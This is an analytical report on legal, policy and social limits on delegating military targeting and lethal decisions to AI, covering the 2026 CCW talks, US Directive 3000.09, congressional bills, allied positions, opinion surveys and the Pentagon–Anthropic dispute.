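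The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the draft's wording changed on the final night. At about 2 am, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3.30 am, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

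States ended up with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The experts will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Excélsior reports that Washington had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, so Løvold's view that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is a little too strong. But either country can still veto a binding instrument in 2028.

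### Are decision-support systems covered?

The September text probably doesn't cover a program that waits for approval, because the text deals with autonomous weapons and such a program doesn't attack anything. On that reading, it covers neither Lavender nor Maven.

Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, however its owner normally uses it. Just before the text's adoption, In den Bosch told delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description and that the purpose of the design is irrelevant. A drone that can find and attack targets alone would therefore count even if its owner always kept an operator in charge. A weapon that chose among all the tanks in an area would also count, but one limited to a particular formation that people had identified would not. Targeting software connected to a gun is harder to classify. If an officer can switch off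 the approval step, the two together may be able to attack without anyone's approval, and In den Bosch's explanation did not address such combinations.

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to any strike that software recommends. Amoroso and colleagues argue that these rules already require meaningful human control over decision-support systems. They want systems designed around human judgement, a clear division of responsibility within the chain of command, and training against automation bias. They would prefer to set these requirements in a treaty, with national doctrine and military manuals as the fallback. The fallback looks more likely for now, because the mandate agreed in November covers autonomous weapons rather than decision-support systems, and states struggled to agree even to continue those talks.

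## Which national rules limit what may be delegated?

Until states agree on a treaty, the most specific limits on delegation are those armed forces set for themselves. The most detailed public example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department reissued it in January 2023. The directive binds everyone in the department, but because it is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

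President Trump has told the Pentagon to do that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, allowed 90 days for an update and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The 2023 text therefore seems to have still been in force in early December, though outsiders can't be certain. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note in *The NDAA* (2026) that the Pentagon must brief congressional committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the briefing need not be public.

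### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main rule in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapon systems must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "target selection" but not "appropriate".

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, reads the phrase broadly. In her view, it requires people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A person who assesses the area and decides to launch has met the standard, and the weapon can then operate by itself. On this reading, the directive allows a person to authorise the weapon's use in advance and be out of the loop when it fires.

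Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns.

A good reason to use a flexible word is that a torpedo defence and a drone that hunts for tanks need different kinds of human involvement, so one fixed rule would probably suit neither. The drawback is that officers and investigators can't easily tell when a weapon falls short of the standard.

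The design rule also does not guarantee that a hurried operator will exercise the careful judgement a weapon allows. The directive partly deals with this by requiring operators to act with "appropriate care" and the services to certify operators' training. It is more concrete about the operator's display, which must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive does not set a minimum review time.

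### Senior review and testing

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

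Before development, the officials check that the design lets people exercise judgement, accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need test evidence that operators can exercise that judgement. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that somebody will monitor changes in its data and surroundings. The officials approve a weapon and a way of using it, but not individual attacks, which may come years later.

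An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially, or if the enemy's expected countermeasures do. Whether a review is required therefore depends largely on how "substantially" is interpreted, and a supplier may update the weapon's software many times before anyone decides that the combined changes amount to a different weapon.

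The testing duties apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from the senior review. Testers must use realistic conditions with an adaptive adversary and look for unanticipated behaviour. After initial operational testing, they must also check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive requires the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate. It adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

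Testing on this scale needs staff, but *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any official who would have carried it out. The waiver covers only the review, so the duties on testing, human judgement and the law of war still apply. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, in unclassified form, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to report again if it extends a waiver beyond that period.

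The public knows little about how the review works in practice. No weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch. Asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The Pentagon must now send Congress annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029.

### The exemption for attacks that leave no time

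The directive lets some autonomous weapons skip the senior review because an attack may come too fast, or in numbers too large, for people to approve each shot. To qualify under this exemption, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
- It selects and attacks only materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles, drones, vehicles and aircraft.
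- It is for local defence of an installation with people in it, or of a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board.
- It intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks".

A time-critical attack gives the defender very little warning. A saturation attack, such as the drone swarm that worries Palmer, uses so many weapons at once that the defenders can't deal with each in turn. The directive doesn't define either term by a number of seconds or weapons.

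The table applies the rules to some typical cases, assuming that no earlier approval covers the weapon.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's guns automatically shoot down incoming missiles while the crew can stop them | No | Supervised local defence |
| A battery several kilometres away does the same for a staffed base | No | The exemption includes networked defence |
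| A missile-defence battery fires automatically and its crew has no way to stop it | Yes | No operator can intervene |
| A sentry gun picks out and shoots people near a base's fence | Yes | People are not materiel |
| A drone searches enemy territory for radars and attacks those it finds | Yes | This is not local defence |
| An interceptor steers itself into a drone that an operator selected | No | The weapon is semi-autonomous |
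| Software ranks buildings for an officer to approve | The directive doesn't apply | Software of this kind is not a weapon system |

The exemption fits the distinction that Amoroso and colleagues draw between time shortages caused by a threat and those that commanders create. A headquarters that has nominated 10,000 targets can't use the exemption to strike them, however little time it has for each.

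The exemption for materiel targets includes those with people inside. A fighter jet is materiel in this sense, as was the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. An exempt weapon can therefore kill a crew whose aircraft it has misclassified, and the supervising operator may have only seconds to notice. A weapon that selects people as targets must go through the full senior review, but officials may approve it.

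A related exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. They too may select only materiel, but the exemption isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon guarding a drone boat could therefore be exempt from review even if its operator had ten minutes to examine an approaching vessel. This is harder to justify by the need for speed, especially since the boat has no crew to protect.

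All of these weapons must still pass testing and a legal review. Defense Secretary Hegseth has told the department to speed up these and other checks for counter-drone systems, many of which could qualify for the local-defence exemption. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September that sets a 10-day target for their legal reviews, once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation.

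Avoiding duplicate paperwork is sensible when drones are already attacking bases, but a reviewer who must justify every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful cases. The memorandum speeds up approval of the equipment but leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, so operators get no new permission to fire.

### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover Maven when Maven ranks targets for a person to approve, although much of the time saving comes from this use. Under the directive, the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate include identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator and prioritising selected ones. A missile launcher that performs these functions has to meet the testing rules, but a headquarters server doesn't, even if it performs them for a whole campaign.

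The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. But testing the missiles used in the Minab strike would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the target list.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a separate weapon system. The testing and legal duties would then apply to it, but the senior review might not. If an officer approves each target, the software and the missile together look like a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from that review. The directive does not test whether the officer really examined the recommendation, so a 20-second approval could count the same as an hour's study.

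Less binding rules cover targeting software. The Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020 require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting such principles into practice, including oversight and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, says the department has signalled that the memorandum should be followed but has not made it a department instruction.

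Czyz directed an audit of how well the Pentagon follows the tenets, which GAO published on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. Some of the projects identify targets automatically or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives these results:

- Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
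- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.
- The division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole department, and the officials were reporting on their own work. The staffing figure is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on the sample. Three people can't give much help to 300 projects, and officials told GAO that more access to expertise would help.

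### The memoranda of January and June 2026

Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January changed what officials can expect their superiors to reward, though it did not amend the directive. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statements that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. Hegseth also required contracts to allow the military "any lawful use" of suppliers' models. Liang infers from this requirement that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

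The White House memorandum of June calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The new version of Directive 3000.09 must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum doesn't mention "human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep or replace that phrase in the directive.

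The June memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had included a rule on decision-support software, which barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The White House ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days, as well as a classified annex, so a similar rule may exist but not be public. If not, the change has widened the gap in the directive.

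### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could close the gap through the annual defence act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. In June the armed services committees of both chambers approved drafts that address AI and autonomous weapons in rather different ways.

The Senate committee would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the senior review. It would also require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", wording close to Senator Kelly's proposed amendment. Liang lists requirements for a system, including human supervision, a way to stop it, manual control as a fallback, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Those records could be the most useful part, because after a wrong strike investigators could see what the software had recommended and why, instead of relying on the memories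 of tired staff.

The Senate text also encourages autonomy, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only outright ban Liang reports concerns the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, the text regulates how people supervise the machine but doesn't reserve any decision for them. It also doesn't address the directive's waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the waiver would survive.

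The House committee's draft gives the Pentagon more discretion but addresses targeting software more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The provision lists software for operational planning, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending engagements, a description that fits Maven well. The Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for such systems and, within a year, update its autonomous-weapons policy with procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force.

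Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, calls this a "big change". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reaches a decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that Congress won't loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. His concern applies more to the Senate's detailed requirements than to guidelines that the Pentagon writes and can revise. But the House wording doesn't specify what the guidelines must contain. They could require a recent image for every strike on a building, which would have helped at Minab, or only give a general reminder to use AI responsibly, which would not have.

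None of these provisions had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a vote to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. The rules on autonomous weapons can't advance without the rest of the bill, even though they were not the obstacle.

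After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain, with the two chambers still to negotiate and pass it. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine as expecting them to settle it at the same time as defence spending. In early December the Pentagon was still planning to work with Congress on powers for its new autonomous warfare command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. It is too early to say which provisions will survive. If Congress doesn't pass the act before its term ends in January, the bills lapse and a new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers, will have to start again.

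### Britain, NATO and China

The table compares the American directive with British, NATO and Chinese positions.

| | What it forbids | What it encourages or leaves open | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Fielding a non-exempt autonomous weapon without senior approval | How much human judgement is "appropriate" | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
| British policy, including JSP 936 | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Teaming as the usual way to adopt AI | The government can change the policy without legislation |
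| NATO's principles | No specific weapon or use | Lawful, accountable, traceable and governable AI | Each member decides how to apply them |
| China's stated position | Weapons with a list of extreme features | Highly autonomous weapons that people can control and suspend | Not public |

Britain's 2022 policy statement does not rule out AI in weapons, and its idea of human involvement includes setting a system's limits in advance as well as supervising it in real time. The British ban is therefore narrower than it sounds. A drone that chose its own target within an area and time set by an officer might comply, as it might under Sayler's reading of the American rule.

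Britain differs more in what its rules cover. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy from November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, including software that only makes recommendations. A British version of Maven would therefore fall under it even though Maven is not a weapon. The policy requires defence organisations to assess ethical risks and to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. But its rules mostly govern how the ministry develops and approves a system, so an officer with a long target list could still have very little time for each decision.

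NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles also cover decision-support software, such as the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. But they are political commitments, and NATO has no body that can punish a member for ignoring them.

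The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its human oversight requirement for high-risk AI therefore doesn't apply to military targeting systems.

China told the UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the paper is usually understood, the definition covers almost nothing an army would want to buy. For example, it excludes a drone that can be switched off, even if nobody would have time to do so.

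The working paper is a proposal for international rules and doesn't bind Chinese commanders. China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell who in its armed forces must approve an autonomous weapon, or whether a recommendation from targeting software needs any particular check before a strike.

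## What social limits apply beyond the law?

A government that wanted to delegate more to machines could rewrite most of these national rules by itself. It would still need voters to tolerate the policy, officers to use the machines, companies to sell the software, and allies to share bases and intelligence. Each of these groups can slow delegation that the law allows, and so can the difficulty of deciding who is to blame when a machine kills the wrong person.

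### Public acceptance

In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how appropriate the respondents found six military uses of AI.

| What the AI does | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
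| Supplies information | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Makes suggestions during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack, using live data |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones and gave the autonomous weapon the lowest score. But that weapon's average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The question described a defensive system, so a drone that hunts for people would probably have scored lower.

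The question about suggested attacks left out who examines the suggestions and for how long. Respondents who accepted this use may have pictured a commander weighing the options rather than an officer approving a name in 20 seconds. Public opinion, as this survey measures it, is therefore a limit on giving machines formal authority, but the survey provides little evidence about decisions that people approve without really examining them.

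The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society in general, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the autonomous weapon, but not of the six uses taken together. People who see AI as dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. One possible reason is that these people want their own side to have a powerful technology that its enemies are also developing.

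Results also depend on what respondents are told about the weapon. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter added questions about autonomous weapons to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, and she described the survey in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. She wrote in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that a majority of respondents opposed the weapons, including a majority of the military personnel surveyed. The finding mattered to campaigners because a clause in the law of war refers to the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover.

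Before he worked at the Pentagon, Michael Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question, but asked some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect US troops or would work better than the alternatives. According to Lushenko's summary in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), support rose when the weapons protected soldiers, and international competition could raise it too. Carpenter called the experiment biased. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that a question without such details has its own problem, because people who oppose all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

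Both have a point. Carpenter's question captures a first reaction, which may be poorly informed. But people who are told that a weapon works better than the alternatives are being asked to set aside one of the main reasons for objecting to it. A government seeking public support would describe the weapon much as Horowitz's experiment did.

Claims about accuracy seem to sway opinion on autonomous weapons the most. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how Americans responded to three worries about these weapons: that they make mistakes, that nobody is clearly responsible for what they do, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. According to the summary in Peace Research Center Prague's *Algorithmic Aversion*, opinion quickly turned in favour of autonomous weapons when people read that these were less likely than human-operated weapons to misidentify targets.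 Mentioning responsibility or dignity made little difference.

The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect.

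In these experiments, the researchers supplied the accuracy claim and respondents had no reason to doubt it. In practice, the claim would come from the armed forces or a manufacturer, and voters would struggle to check it. The Air Force, for example, judged its own DASH results. Public opposition is therefore a fairly weak limit, at least until a visible mistake discredits the official figures.

### Trust within armed forces

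An officer who distrusts a system can check everything it does and cancel out the time it was meant to save. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied what affects this trust. The sample in *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) was nearly 100 officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws many of its future generals and admirals. It was limited to officers who were available to take part, so it doesn't represent the whole officer corps.

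Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. Lushenko randomly varied features such as the degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths and which other country had the technology. The officers rated their trust, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

- Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Systems that people operated manually also scored lower than those with shared control.
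- It rose from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise.
- The highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, a much larger effect than that of full autonomy (0.09).
- International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.
- Whether an adversary had also adopted the technology made no clear difference.

Full autonomy lowered trust further when the machine carried out strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". But the officers rated even fully autonomous systems above the middle of the trust scale, and civilian deaths mattered more to them than who was in control. They might therefore trust an autonomous system with a good record more readily than a supervised one that kept killing civilians.

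Distrust may be stronger among people whose lives depend on the machine. Lushenko cites research by Macdonald and Schneider, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, would accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. His *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

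It is less clear how trust varies with the level of the decision. Lushenko presents his results as evidence about strategic decisions, but his scenario describes a technology that troops use in battle, not a program that advises a general on whether to escalate. He also didn't compare different levels of decision. He thinks his findings probably apply to all levels, and cites a British study in which senior officers weighed similar factors for tactical, operational and strategic uses. But he also cites work showing that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. Officers could use the same criteria in both settings and still demand more human control in one.

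That gap in the evidence matters because machines may influence plans more often than they decide whether to shoot. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss the argument that machine decisions are more likely at the strategic level than at the "kill or don't-kill level". An officer who refuses to let a drone fire by itself might still follow a campaign plan that software wrote.

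Lushenko notes that officers who distrust AI may still have to adopt it if their superiors order it, though senior officers have some say over how. Armed forces have usually tried to win trust by promising meaningful human control. RUSI's *Trust in AI* argues that this is no longer enough, because AI is advancing fast and will play a part in many command tasks. If a headquarters runs dozens of programs, officers can't closely supervise each one and will have to rely on testing and experience.

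### Responsibility and blame

Commanders have legal duties to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but whether it is fair to blame them for a machine's act is a separate moral question. In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered who that might be when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it:

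- **The programmer.** If the designers warned the armed forces that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the users accepted that risk. And the more the machine learns and chooses for itself, the less its makers can predict or control what it does.
- **The commander.** The commander sent the weapon but didn't choose the target. If orders no longer determine what the weapon attacks, Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the person who gave them.
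- **The machine.** Punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer or care about what happens to it, so nobody can hold a machine responsible.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no one can be held responsible for what they do. He compared them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to act in ways their commanders can't control but not independent enough to bear full responsibility.

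The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy. They choose the weapon, the place and the time, and they know or should know how often the weapon fails. An artillery officer who fires near a village can't predict where each shell will land, but is still responsible for choosing to fire. Sparrow anticipated this comparison and thought it worked for weapons that are only inaccurate, but not for a machine that chooses its targets for its own reasons.

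Sparrow had in mind a machine much more independent than today's weapons. A drone that recognises propane tanks has no reasons of its own in that sense, and the operators who reportedly sent one to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could foresee what it would attack. The reply works well for most current weapons, but less well when testing hasn't shown how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions or when the commander had no practical way to refuse it.

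In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos's snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement, radio intercepts seemed to confirm it, and he authorised them to fire. The position was the wrong one, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, although he had relied on other people's reports. But he could have questioned his snipers before giving the order, which is harder to do with a program.

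The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite injustice, in which somebody takes blame they don't deserve. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she compared operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Operators who take the blame protect the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they misunderstood. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argued that attention to those errors obscured how automation had shaped the situation.

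An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds could be in the same position. This might slow delegation, because officers who expect to take the blame may ask for written protection or refuse to sign. Lushenko found some evidence that officers trusted AI more if they believed Congress should approve its use, and he suggests that political approval could help shield commanders from blame. But blaming officers might also speed delegation up, because senior leaders have less reason to slow the process down if a junior officer takes the blame for each mistake.

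In the experiments on Americans, reading about command responsibility barely changed participants' views, which suggests that voters won't demand action on the responsibility gap. The gap therefore limits delegation mainly because soldiers, lawyers and campaigners take it seriously.

### Refusal by suppliers and their staff

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, which can attach conditions to its use. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the image-analysis programme from which Maven Smart System developed. Google chose not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

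The largest dispute so far is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which Anthropic says the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September the department insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

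According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves and that AI surveillance threatens civil liberties. The Pentagon holds that once it has bought a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. The Pentagon has a reasonable democratic argument, because voters elect the government and not the company's directors. But a company is normally free to refuse a contract, and a customer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

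The government went further than switching suppliers. Defense Secretary Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. He also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million.

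The military nevertheless kept using Claude in the bombing campaign against Iran because the model was deeply embedded in military systems, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

Hegseth had made the designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached different results.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
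|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Federal supply chain law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
| Decision | Suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August | Upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that built-in restrictions would block tasks it considered authorised |

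In California, Judge Rita Lin found for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the company had no hidden access to models running in national security systems. The government's conduct weakened its case, because the government had tried to compel Anthropic to supply the technology and was still discussing the use of a newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

The appeals court judges said they did not disagree with the California ruling. But the law before them concerned "what Anthropic does, not why", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ban does not cover other federal agencies.

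On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argues that the ruling lets the government apply a law against hostile foreign suppliers to any of its contractors. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of wide importance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

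The dispute shows two weaknesses in this limit. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, so if a competitor offers a comparable model without the restriction, a refusal only delays delegation. And if the September ruling stands, other companies may decide that safety restrictions aren't worth the risk of losing defence customers.

Anthropic's restriction was also narrow. It covered lethal autonomous warfare but apparently didn't prevent Claude from helping to generate and rank targets in Maven while a person approved each strike. Like the public in the Ipsos survey, the company objected to removing the person but not to giving that person too little time.

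### Legitimacy among allies

A government can lose its allies' support over a lawful strike. In British targeting, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it should go ahead, according to the War on the Rocks commentary on military AI. In the commentary's hypothetical example, a senior enemy commander is in a compound near an important cultural site. The expected civilian harm is within legal limits, but the commander is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. A strike would probably end the talks and produce pictures that allied governments would find hard to defend. If the commander is about to leave, the policy adviser has very little time to raise these concerns.

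The commentary argues that Western alliances depend on restraint, so a force that drops this kind of review to act faster could lose more than it gains. The argument is plausible, but it rests on principle and a hypothetical case, not on a real example of an ally withdrawing.

Allies sometimes withhold help because of how a partner fights. In August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports of military equipment that Israel could use in Gaza, then lifted the restriction in November. Germany objected to Israel's planned offensive, not to targeting software, which NATO itself has bought. This suggests that allies react more to civilian deaths and the aims of a war than to how staffs select targets. If so, a government that delegates decisions to machines would lose support mainly when people could connect the delegation to a particular disaster.

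### Would opposition survive a successful war?

Limited evidence suggests that public opposition to computer-controlled warfare weakens when people feel threatened. *The Citizen's View of "Meaningful Human Control"*, a survey run by the company Lone Star, found that German opinion of it moved from sceptical in 2023 to favourable overall in 2024. British opinion went from negative to nearly neutral, while American opinion changed least. Lone Star suggests that Russia's attacks on Ukraine may have influenced the Germans, but the survey can't establish the cause.

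Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukrainians or Israelis, whose views would be better evidence because their armies use these systems in wars close to home. They also finished their fieldwork before the Iran campaign began, so their results don't show how people reacted to the first day's thousand targets or to the deaths at Minab.

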